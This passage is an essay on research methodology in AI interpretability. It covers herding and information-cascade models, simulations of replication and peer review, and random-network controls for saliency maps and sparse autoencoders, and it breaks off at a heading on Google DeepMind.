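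Furman welcomed such work but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a network in a realistic way can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected, but forcing it to learn a particular algorithm may make it unlike the networks they care about. Furman didn't consider this impossible to solve, but concluded that researchers can't just raise a score on *InterpBench* and trust the result, as people do with ordinary benchmarks.

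Furman's answer seems right when a method succeeds, since it may find circuits planted in small networks but still miss those that a large network develops by itself. *InterpBench* treats failure as more conclusive, arguing that a method that can't recover known circuits in these networks won't give faithful results in leading language models. That is plausible, but a method might also fail because the planted circuits are unnatural. Even so, a failure shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to use the method.

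Tests with known answers have been especially useful for exposing bad measures of success, such as how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations built from more than 16,000 known features, so researchers can count how many an autoencoder recovers. One type of autoencoder rebuilt the activations better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that on another artificial dataset, three of four leading types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

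Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* in the same way to test the *SAEBench* measures. On one of the two measures that had declined during training, autoencoders that recovered the true features better tended to score worse when the test switched off many entries. Chanin could not check the automatic interpretability ratings this way, because they require a language model to describe each feature in words, and the artificial features have no meaning to describe. To check those ratings, researchers still have to rely on controls such as random networks and shuffled descriptions.

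## Herding around fashionable methods

Researchers who have no reliable way to score methods often judge a method by who else uses it. This can be sensible, since a newcomer has good reason to adopt a method that twenty groups have each tested and kept. Herding is choosing a method because others have chosen it, beyond what the evidence warrants. From outside, it looks the same as justified convergence because most of the field ends up using one method either way, but fewer of the users have their own evidence for it. If only one of the twenty groups had tested the method and the rest had copied that group, the newcomer would have evidence from only one test.

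### Choices without evidence

Careful, honest people can herd. In 1992, economists described how this happens with a model called an information cascade, in which people choose one after another and see the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates the model with people drawing marbles from a bag. The same reasoning applies to research methods.

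Suppose method B is better than method A, but nobody knows this. Each researcher in turn runs a private pilot study, which favours the better method 70% of the time, and then announces a choice. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own pilot. The first two researchers get misleading pilots and choose A. The third researcher's pilot favours B, but the third can work out that the first two pilots favoured A, and so chooses A as well. The fourth learns nothing from this choice, because the third would have chosen A whatever their own pilot showed. The fourth and everyone later are therefore in the same position as the third, and also choose A whatever their own pilots show.

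The first two pilots both mislead with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both point the right way with probability 0.49. If they disagree, they cancel out and the third researcher starts afresh. The chance that the community settles on the worse method is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

If a hundred researchers had published their pilot results, and not only their choice of method, about 70 of those results would have favoured B, and hardly anyone would have chosen the wrong method.

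Zollman reports that groups in laboratory experiments do waste information in roughly this way. Some participants trust their own evidence more than they should in theory, which helps those who come after them. Others fail to realise that late announcements carry little information, which makes the cascade worse.

Interpretability researchers usually publish evidence along with their choices, so the pure cascade is too pessimistic a model of their behavior. But they often share failures only in private, so newcomers see who adopted a method but seldom who tried it and gave up. Some researchers may also use a method they privately doubt. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models researchers who want to match their colleagues, and finds that many can have accurate beliefs and still act against them.

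### Results that travel too fast

Publishing all the evidence would prevent this cascade, but a community that shares everything quickly can go wrong in another way, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed with a simulation in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

In the model, everyone knows that method A works 50% of the time. Method B is new and works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. They start with different degrees of confidence in B. In each round, each researcher runs 1,000 trials of the method they think is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update their confidence based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Only results from B change their confidence, because A's rate is already known. If everyone comes to prefer A, nobody tests B again, so the mistake is permanent.

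When B succeeds k times in a batch of 1,000, the odds that B is better change by a factor of

(0.501 / 0.499)^(2k − 1000)

An unlucky batch with 470 successes multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 0.79. A researcher who was 55% confident in B drops to 49% and abandons it. A batch at least this bad comes up about 3% of the time. If ten researchers all see the batch and no other result offsets it, everyone who was less than 56% confident in B abandons it. If they sit in a ring and share results only with their two neighbours, seven of them never see the bad batch, and those of the seven who favour B keep testing it.

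Stubbornness has a similar effect, because researchers with strong initial opinions keep testing a method despite a run of unlucky results. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of helping groups solve problems also work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer. Groups that do this take longer to reach consensus.

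Later work found that slow sharing does help, but only on hard problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once B worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger communities. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring settled on the better method in every run and the fully connected community did so in 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

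Rosenstock and colleagues also found that the ring's advantage grew as batches of trials got smaller, because researchers who update after every few trials see more short, misleading runs. Quick sharing is therefore most dangerous when studies are small, and a community can reduce the danger by running larger studies before reacting to the results. It can also ask researchers to keep trying methods they think are worse. In a related model, researchers who did this often enough performed better when everyone was connected.

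Interpretability meets one of the conditions for the effect, since its methods can be hard to tell apart. When Chanin compared four autoencoder designs, for example, the winner varied with the random seed. But the field has far more than ten researchers, and Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which version of the model, so it would be rash on this basis to advise interpretability researchers to share less.

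### Copying what looks successful

Researchers in both of those models are trying to find the better method. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed that weak methods can also spread because they produce more papers, even if nobody prefers them or intends to cut corners.

Their simulation has 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses and publish only the positive results when a hypothesis is new. One hypothesis in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate is

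α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

so more effort means fewer false positives. Effort also takes time, and a laboratory begins a new study in any given round with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. With W fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following results for a careful laboratory and a hasty one:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Studies begun per 100 rounds | 62.5 | 76.5 |
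| Papers published per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of those papers that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes about two and a half times as much as a careful one, mostly because it gets more false positives. Every round, an old laboratory closes and a productive one founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes. Over many generations, average effort falls to almost nothing.

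Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort still collapsed when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a new result. Careful laboratories can do better on average under such rules, but a few hasty ones escape detection by luck and publish the most, so their methods spread.

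The simulation itself contained a mistake. Kohrt rebuilt it from the published description and got a different result in one experiment (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023, *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*). The original code always used the starting replication rate instead of each laboratory's own. In the corrected version, laboratories go through a phase of doing almost only hasty replications, which are easy to publish, before they return to hasty new work. The main conclusion still held, and Smaldino and McElreath published a correction. The error had lasted seven years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that just reading the code would have caught it.

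A more debatable assumption is that effort never makes a laboratory miss true discoveries. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) adapts the model so that work to avoid false positives also causes some true discoveries to be missed. Defenders of speed say something similar about checks. Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that careers seldom depend on output alone. Still, part of the mechanism probably applies to interpretability. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of entries to describe from almost any network, including one with random weights, so a student who uses it rarely ends up with nothing to report. Such methods may spread for this reason alone.

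Researchers also copy success deliberately. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) tested what happens when researchers can't measure success well. They ran 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists collected data, fitted theories to them and copied parts of one another's theories. The artificial scientists could see only how well a theory fitted the data collected so far, while Louis and Dubova could also see how well it described the simulated world. The gap between these two measures grew sharply as the simulated world became more complex.

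A strong preference for copying theories that seemed successful improved the worst theories, made the best ones worse, and barely changed the average. It also made the scientists' predictions much more alike. Copying therefore helps scientists avoid terrible methods but makes excellent ones harder to find, which is a bad tradeoff for a field that still lacks the right concepts.

### Into sparse autoencoders and out again

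Counts of interpretability papers by method and year are hard to find, so the evidence of herding in the field is mostly indirect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing, most of them from 2024 or later. That is a lot of work in a short time, but the count doesn't show what share of the field it represents. When Heap and colleagues published their results on random networks, a forum commenter who admitted to being an outsider guessed that the share was 50%. The commenter also reasoned that so many talented people were unlikely to have gone wrong, and this kind of reasoning keeps a cascade going.

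In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for other researchers. For example, its 2023 results with sparse autoencoders set off a "flurry" of follow-up work, of which they cite eleven examples from 2024 alone. Yet researchers in language processing had been publishing on sparse representations since 2018 without attracting as much follow-up. Anthropic's prestige may explain the difference, but so may the quality of its results, which were about the kind of model that researchers now wanted to understand.

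Newcomers also tend to enter the field by the same few routes. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains people for AI safety research, a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. They note that charities have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that popular beginners' guides often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who follows such a guide can easily miss older lessons, such as the finding in 2018 and 2019 that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

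Shared tools then made the popular method easier to use. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI announced ready-made sparse autoencoders for every layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, along with plans for a system to explain their features automatically. A student with three months and little computing power could reasonably choose them over an untested method that would take two months to build. That choice is weak evidence about which method is better, but later students may still treat it as an endorsement.

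Garriga-Alonso's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* suggests that researchers also followed a large laboratory when they moved away from sparse autoencoders. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers Nanda mentored. The turning point seemed to come when Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote that it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders and was moving to probes. People then told Garriga-Alonso that the method didn't work, a reaction Garriga-Alonso considers an overcorrection. This is one person's impression, and Garriga-Alonso admits that sparse autoencoders had been no help in their own research.

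Nanda has asked others to follow his team's change of direction because of the arguments for it, not because a large laboratory made it. Google DeepMind's decision would then count as one piece of evidence, however many people it influenced. The team also published its reasons, so researchers who read them and agreed were not herding, even if they all changed direction at the same time.

The field was never completely uniform. Some researchers left earlier for other reasons, including Lee Sharkey's group, which switched to decomposing weights because of theoretical doubts about how networks represent concepts. Overall, the evidence makes some herding likely, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the enthusiasm went beyond what the results justified.

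### What a crowd is good for

A field can also divide its effort among too many methods. If fifty researchers each use a different method, nobody builds good software for any of the methods, supervisors can't easily help one another's students, and a flaw in one method may go unnoticed because too few people understand the method well enough to spot it.

Popularity brought scrutiny to sparse autoencoders. Within about three years of the 2023 results, researchers had built a standard set of tests, compared trained networks with random ones, and evaluated the tests themselves. Because many groups used the method, researchers could also investigate disagreements between studies. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss two studies that reached different conclusions about whether autoencoder features help to classify text. Both had combined activations from several words, so that step alone could not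 explain the difference, but one of them showed that the features' advantage shrank against a stronger baseline.

A popular method doesn't always get much scrutiny, though, as the long search for depression genes showed. Its flaws come to light quickly only when some researchers test the method instead of just applying it.

### Whether sloppiness is to blame

Researchers in the cascade model reason perfectly and still follow one another, which suggests that sloppiness does not cause herding. Sloppiness does make them more likely to settle on the worse method. The chance of that rises from 16% to 31% if hasty pilots are right only 60% of the time instead of 70%, and falls to about 1% if careful pilots are right 90% of the time. The careful researchers also converge sooner, because their first two pilots agree 82% of the time, compared with 52% for the hasty ones.

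This calculation assumes that the pilots' errors are random. A systematic error does more harm when researchers herd around one method, because a single missing control can mislead everyone who uses it.

Demanding standards can also cause herding if they reward whatever is easiest to measure. If reviewers insist on a benchmark score, an ambitious student will choose another variant of the sparse autoencoder, which can be scored on *SAEBench*, over a new method that may have no comparable benchmark. Smaldino and McElreath likewise warn that researchers can game stricter publication standards as long as their success depends on publishing.

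Asking for practical results has a similar drawback. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wants the field to remain "creative, chaotic", but also recommends looking for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. Potts concedes that this favours some approaches and could narrow the field, but still thinks it is a good bet.

Standards are less likely to narrow the field if they depend on what a paper claims instead of which method it uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose grading evidence this way. If a paper claims to identify what a feature means, a label based on a few selected examples is weak evidence, and a description that also rules out similar features is much stronger. A researcher with a new method can meet that standard without waiting for a benchmark. They can also run a comparison with a random network, which works for almost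 any method meant to show what a network has learned.

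## Simulations of checking before or after publication

Researchers can compare a trained network with a random one before they publish, or leave that comparison to whoever later takes an interest in the result. Waiting saves work, because most papers attract little interest. Several groups in psychology, medicine and statistics have used simulations to estimate how much work it saves and when it stops saving any. The tradeoff is the same in interpretability.

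### The same discoveries for fewer experiments

Lewandowsky and Oberauer simulated a community of psychologists running 100 experiments. Each experiment tests one cell of a ten-by-ten grid, which pairs one treatment with one outcome. On average, 9% of the cells contain a true effect. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting and compared two policies.

Under the first policy, researchers repeat every positive result themselves and publish only those that replicate. Under the second, they publish every positive result immediately, and the community repeats only the results it finds interesting. Lewandowsky and Oberauer used citations to represent interest. They fitted a curve to the citation counts of 1,665 psychology articles from 2014, assigned each simulated result a citation count drawn at random from that curve, and treated roughly the top 10% as interesting.

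Both policies found equally many true and interesting effects, but checking first took about ten more experiments per run, or about 10% of the total effort. Some arithmetic shows why. If studies detect a true effect 80% of the time and a tenth of results are interesting, the community can expect

9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.58

interesting true effects per run that pass both the first study and the replication. The order of the factors doesn't change the product, so it doesn't matter for discovery whether the community considers interest before or after the replication. It matters for cost, because a replication uses up an experiment while judging interest is free in the model. The 100 experiments produce 11.75 positive results on average. The first policy repeats all of them and the second repeats only one or two.

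Checking before publication adds more experiments when researchers have a good theory. In this version of the simulation, the true effects lie close together in a four-by-four block, and researchers with a perfect theory run every experiment inside it. About nine of the block's sixteen cells contain a true effect, so 100 experiments give roughly 47 positive results, nearly all of them true. Repeating all of these before publication took nearly 40% more experiments in total than checking afterwards. The increase was 50% or more when Lewandowsky and Oberauer also counted convincing null results as worth repeating, since a null result is evidence against a theory that predicted an effect.

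In this model, checking results before publication takes the least work in exploratory research, where few results are positive and many of those are false. This counts against a common defense of speed in interpretability, that the field lacks a good theory.

### How far the result holds

Lewandowsky and Oberauer tested whether their result held under different assumptions. They lowered the chance of detecting a true effect to 50%, used Bayesian statistics, and let researchers add up to five batches of participants until a result became positive. They also raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 20%, removed all the true effects, and varied the cutoff for interest from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Publishing first still required fewer experiments every time. Its advantage disappears only if the community finds every result equally interesting, because the community then repeats every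 experiment under both policies.

They also simulated extreme fraud, in which researchers declare every first result positive and only the later replications are honest. This wasted other people's experiments and led the community to accept more false effects. So publishing before checking doesn't mean people can publish whatever they like.

The tests show that publishing first still takes fewer resources than checking first, but they don't show that the results stay reliable. If the false-positive rate is 20% in both the original studies and the replications, either policy produces a much worse literature.

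Replication Index's *Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020) criticises Lewandowsky and Oberauer's model for assuming honest studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, because replication matters least under those conditions. This is partly unfair, since they also tested it with weaker and less honest studies. More convincingly, it objects that the title of their paper, *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, suggests that original studies needn't be very replicable, when the simulation only addresses which of them to repeat.

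Real research seems to be less reliable than the honest community in the model. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, mostly with enough data to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. About 49% of the papers replicated. In the model, equally powerful replications would confirm a little over 60% of the honest positive results, or about 30% if the original studies had a false-positive rate of 20%. The real 49% lies between these figures, but the comparison depends on the guess that 9% of hypotheses are true.

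Publishing first also creates more papers to review. Lewandowsky and Oberauer estimate 16 hours of reviewing and editing per paper, or 188 hours for 11.75 papers, and think that ten replications would take longer. On these figures, publishing first saves time only if a replication takes more than about 19 hours. Most psychology replications probably do, but some interpretability checks take only an afternoon.

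### When other researchers don't wait

In the model, nobody builds on a finding until somebody has replicated it. Under both policies, the community therefore checks results early, at least those it goes on to use. Replication also exposes errors completely, since the community drops any result that fails.

Lewandowsky and Oberauer recognise that real readers may trust unreplicated results too much, especially if they can't afford to repeat them. They propose five safeguards:

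- Journals publish unreplicated findings provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citing them or covering them in the media.
- Each provisional paper includes an invitation to replicate it.
- If a replication succeeds, the replicators become coauthors of a permanent version.
- If it fails, the journal publicly withdraws the paper and credits the replicators in a form that others can cite.
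- If nobody tries, the paper becomes permanent after the embargo, with a note that it attracted no interest in replication.

The embargo on citation matters most, because it would stop other researchers from building on a result too early. Interpretability researchers can cite a preprint or a forum post on the day it appears.

A small change to the model shows what happens without an embargo. Of the 11.75 positive results, 4.55 are false. Suppose that each false result leads other researchers to carry out w follow-up studies, all of them wasted, and that nobody replicates the result first. Checking everything before publication costs about ten extra experiments, so it pays if

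4.55 × w > 10

which means that w must be greater than about 2.2. (This ignores the one false result in twenty that would pass the check by chance.) If the false-positive rate is 20%, the community has 25.4 positive results to check and 18.2 of them are false, so checking first pays once w exceeds about 1.4.

These are averages, and one popular false result could account for all ten wasted studies. A popular result can attract that many quickly. Anthropic's 2023 results with sparse autoencoders, which nobody has shown to be false, drew at least eleven follow-up papers in 2024.

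Defenders of publishing first can reasonably reply that researchers mostly follow up interesting results, which are also the ones the community replicates. False results that interest nobody don't waste anyone's time. If somebody replicates each interesting result before follow-up work begins, w falls almost to zero and the community avoids about ten unnecessary checks. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* describes a similar view in computer science, that other laboratories will usually release improved versions of a method's code if the method works, and that demanding full reproducibility from the start could hold back researchers with few resources.

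This reply holds only if the replication comes before most of the follow-up work. In the model, the community knows at once which results are interesting, but researchers often show their interest by building on a result, so some of the waste may occur before anyone sees a reason to check. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a sample of 228 psychology papers that later failed to replicate. A typical paper appeared in 2007 and its failed replication in 2017. Citations were an estimated 14% lower after the failure than they would otherwise have been. The decline grew over time, and some of the remaining citations were critical, but most citations continued.

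The reply also works less well if false results attract extra interest. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. But Lewandowsky and Oberauer had found that citations did not predict whether a study would replicate, and Clark and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed.

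None of these figures measures w, because a citation isn't a follow-up study and many papers cite a result without depending on it. Still, they suggest that a community can't assume its interesting results will be checked in time. There is a much stronger case for leaving uninteresting results unchecked than for delaying checks on interesting ones.

### Patients who act on what doctors publish

An older simulation, from Shrager's *The Promise and Perils of Pre-Publication Review* (2010), includes people who act on published results before anyone else has confirmed them. It follows 1,000 people over 100 years. Some develop a disease that gets worse every year until it kills them, and new patients receive the treatment that looks best in the literature. Doctors can measure a patient's health only very roughly, so a single improvement is weak evidence that the treatment works. They may publish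 a treatment only after the same patient has improved at a set number of consecutive yearly visits.

Shrager varied that number from 1 to 12 and ran each setting 250 times. Some of the results were:

| Improvements required before publication | Average number alive after 100 years | Runs with at least 800 alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 579 | 86 |
| 2 | 528 | 109 |
| 3 | 547 | 115 |
| 5 | 683 | 162 |
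| 7 | 387 | 18 |
| 9 | 310 | 0 |

Requiring five improvements before publication worked best. With a weaker requirement, doctors published many useless treatments. With a requirement of nine or more, they published almost nothing, and patients did about as well as they would have with random treatments. Most runs went either very well or very badly, depending on whether somebody found and published a good treatment early. Stricter requirements made the published treatments better but delayed them, which may explain why results dipped unexpectedly at requirements of two and three, though the difference between one and two was not statistically significant.

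This simulation supports some checking before publication. It also supports defenders of speed who warn against too much checking, because the strictest requirements did much worse than the loosest. Shrager did not let doctors publish failures. If they had been able to, the loosest requirements might have done even better, because patients could have avoided treatments that others had found useless. The best number of replications depends on the invented disease and its measurement error, so the simulation doesn't show that five is the right standard for a real field.

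### Mavericks and boundary testers

Both of those simulations start with a fixed set of effects or treatments to test. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, asked how a community's way of choosing its next hypothesis affects what it finds. Their scientists try to explain an outcome y with up to three factors. They have 14 candidate models, one of which is true. For example, one candidate is

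y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + ε

where x₁ and x₂ are factors, the β's are the sizes of their effects and ε is noise. The third term is an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the other.

The community always has one model as its consensus. At each step, a randomly chosen scientist proposes a rival, collects 100 new observations and compares the two with a standard statistic that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. The winner becomes the new consensus. There are four types of scientist:

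- Theory testers propose a model that differs from the consensus by one factor.
- Mavericks ignore the consensus and pick any model at random.
- Boundary testers add interactions to the consensus, to see whether it holds under other conditions.
- Replicators repeat the previous comparison with new data.

Devezer and colleagues compared simulated communities in which 99% of scientists were of one type with a community split equally among all four types. Communities of mavericks reached the true model fastest, regardless of its complexity or the noise in the data, but replicators reproduced mavericks' results less often than boundary testers' results. Boundary testers' results were almost perfectly reproducible, but their communities took an average of 1,592.5 steps to reach the true model and spent little time there.

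Boundary testers usually compared two false models that were far apart. One of them fitted the data clearly better, so it won again whenever a replicator repeated the comparison. Mavericks sometimes compared models that were close together, so chance could decide the winner. Replication can't show that either model is true, because it only tests whether the same one wins again.

The mixed community did better than the worst single-type community on every measure, and its results varied little. That is a modest standard, but each single-type community did badly on at least one measure. Even a small amount of exploration helped. In a version without replicators, where scientists occasionally proposed a model outside their usual strategy, every community reached the true model in about three to six steps on average when the data had little noise. The ranking also depended on noise. In the same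 version, boundary testers were the most efficient group when the noise was four times as large as the signal.

These results support the argument that a young field needs people who try unlikely ideas. They don't support careless testing, because mavericks differ from everybody else only in what they choose to test. They collect as much data and use the same statistic.

Devezer and colleagues name several limits of their simulation. The simulated scientists have no memory, so a consensus that has won many comparisons can be replaced after losing one. This may exaggerate the value of mavericks, since scientists who remembered past results might search more efficiently. Replicators add nothing to the community's knowledge, because nobody uses their results to decide what to believe or test next. The true model is also always among the candidates.

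That last assumption matters most for interpretability. A maverick who picks at random from 14 models will propose the true one after 14 attempts on average. With 14,000 models it would take 14,000 attempts, and if the true model isn't among the candidates, the maverick will never find it. Defenders of speed believe that interpretability's candidates don't yet include the true hypothesis, and the simulation doesn't show how to invent it.

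### When every repetition contains the same error

The errors in these simulations come mainly from chance or from the choice of which models to compare, whereas a missing control leaves a systematic error in the method. *Openness and Reproducibility* (Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example, in which researchers estimate what proportion of ravens are black using a method that gives the answer one half whatever they observe, so every replication agrees. Two laboratories that share a faulty program can confirm each other's results in the same way.

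More data can make a wrong estimate look more convincing when the analysis ignores measurement error. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which each unit of x raises y by 20, but researchers measure x imprecisely and analyse the data as if their measurements were exact. With 100 observations, the estimated range for the effect was about 8 to 12. A larger sample would narrow that range around the wrong value.

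In Lewandowsky and Oberauer's model, an error that recurs every time would pass the replication under both policies. Checking first would then take more experiments and catch none of these errors, so the timing of a replication would hardly matter. The community needs a different kind of check, such as a control. A control can also take far fewer experiments than the model suggests, because in the model every checked result needs its own experiment. If 18 false results all come from the same flawed method, one comparison with a random network could expose the flaw. Researchers might have to repeat the comparison for networks of different sizes, as Heap and colleagues' results suggest, but they wouldn't need to repeat it for every paper. Running it before the method spreads would prevent all the follow-up work on those 18 results.

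A more worrying implication of Shrager's simulation is that demanding consistent results can favour systematic errors, which are often more consistent than real effects. A drug that makes patients look healthier on the doctors' instrument without making them healthier would produce a series of improvements more easily than a drug that works but gives noisy readings. A stricter requirement would keep out most treatments that had merely been lucky, but it would make the drug with the biased readings look even better.

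Mavericks can't solve this problem by proposing more hypotheses. In Devezer and colleagues' 2019 simulation, every scientist draws data from the same source and compares models in one fixed way. If the data were biased, the true model could lose each time a maverick proposed it, so the community would also need varied methods. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* suggests that agreement between different methods may support a theory better than a direct replication.

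Lewandowsky and Oberauer surveyed 102 people at a psychology symposium, and 87% considered a replication more informative if a different laboratory carried it out. That makes sense if the new laboratory does something differently, but a group that downloads the same ready-made autoencoders may not.

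## What late checks cost: three episodes in interpretability

Four years passed before researchers compared one popular kind of saliency map with maps from a random network. With sparse autoencoders, they made the comparison immediately, but the most awkward result stayed in an appendix. Both cases are documented well enough to show when each check became possible, what it found and how much of the original claim survived. A smaller dispute, about networks that learn to multiply in a mathematical group, shows how a correction can go when almost anyone can re-examine the evidence.

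### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of a photograph that most influenced a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Suppose a network has only two inputs and computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Its gradient is (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and 0.5, the map shows the first input as six times as important as the second.

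Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled, so researchers tried to clean them up. Guided Backpropagation (2014) drops negative influences while tracing the output back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM (2016) combines this with a coarse map of the regions that favour a particular category. The cleaner maps often followed the outline of an object, and they did well on the measures used to compare methods.

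Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A map that shows what a network has learned must change when the weights change, as it does in the two-input example. The team therefore replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on small images, such as handwritten digits, with shuffled labels, so that a 3 might be labeled "7", and checked whether the maps changed.

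Plain gradients passed the test of whether a map depends on the network's weights and training data. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM depended on neither. Someone who used them to work out why a network had made a mistake would have seen much the same picture from an untrained network.

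*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later narrowed this verdict, reporting that the test's outcome depends on the task and the images. If a photograph contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight it. In the 2021 experiments, each picture contained two things, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. If a map reflects what a network learned, the two networks' maps of the same picture should highlight different parts. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version, so it gave no reason to prefer one to the other. It is hard to say which version of the test is fairer, because nobody knows what the correct map of an ordinary photograph is.

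Researchers kept using the control after the dispute ended. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to networks that locate objects in a scene, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier. The 2025 maps changed a great deal when the weights did, and the paper concludes that they highlight what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and such maps can still be wrong.

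Researchers could have run this test in 2014, because every network has random weights before training. Two results published before Guided Backpropagation also gave computer vision researchers a particular reason to try it. As *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* recounts, Jarrett and colleagues found in 2009 that features from an untrained one-layer network worked about as well for some vision tasks as those from a fully trained network. Saxe and colleagues found in 2011 that training often improved performance less than changing the network's design did. We don't know how much harm the delay did, because no one has a good count of the studies that relied on the failed maps in the meantime.

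### The 2023 autoencoders and their control

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a sparse autoencoder could split a small language model's activations into features that were much easier to understand than its neurons. The model had a single layer with 512 neurons. The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations and focused on one with 4,096 features.

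The researchers examined a few features closely, and said they had picked ones that were easy to test. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When the researchers removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. No single neuron did the same job as the feature. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

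To judge the other features, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. Neel Nanda, who was not at Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that the core results seemed to replicate. Anthropic published his comment with the paper.

The team also ran the control, training an autoencoder on the model after shuffling the numbers within each of its weight matrices. Shuffling kept the same values but destroyed whatever structure training had given them. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone contains.

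The scores, given in an appendix, are mixed. Human ratings favoured the trained model. In another test, Anthropic's model Claude read a description of a feature and predicted which tokens the feature would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. But when Claude used the description to predict where the feature would be active, the median score was higher for the shuffled model.

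Bricken and colleagues found that the shuffled model scored higher because it had more features that respond to a single token, which are easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the shuffled model did about as well as ordinary neurons. So by October 2023 there was good evidence that this kind of automatic rating rewards trivial features. The paper's main text compares the ratings for features and neurons but leaves out the shuffled model's higher score.

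### The same control on larger models

Automatic ratings became a standard way to compare autoencoders because nobody can read tens of thousands of features. Heap and colleagues ran the random-network control on the Pythia models and first published their results in January 2025, fifteen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. They say the 2023 work found that such ratings effectively distinguished random from trained one-layer models. That is true of the human ratings and of the predictions about the model's output, but the random model had done better on the activation score, which is closest to the ratings Heap and colleagues used. They seem to have missed that earlier failure, even though they cared enough about the control to repeat it.

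Their study was still worth doing, because a one-layer model might have been a special case and they tested much larger ones. They also tried several kinds of random network. In one, each matrix of random weights had the same mean and spread as the trained matrix it replaced. Another used the weights Pythia had before training.

As with saliency maps, the result of comparing trained networks with random ones depends partly on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work on models that play board games, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that text is unusual because a single word is rare and already carries a meaning, whereas an idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not appear as neatly in the input.

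### A practical test at Google DeepMind

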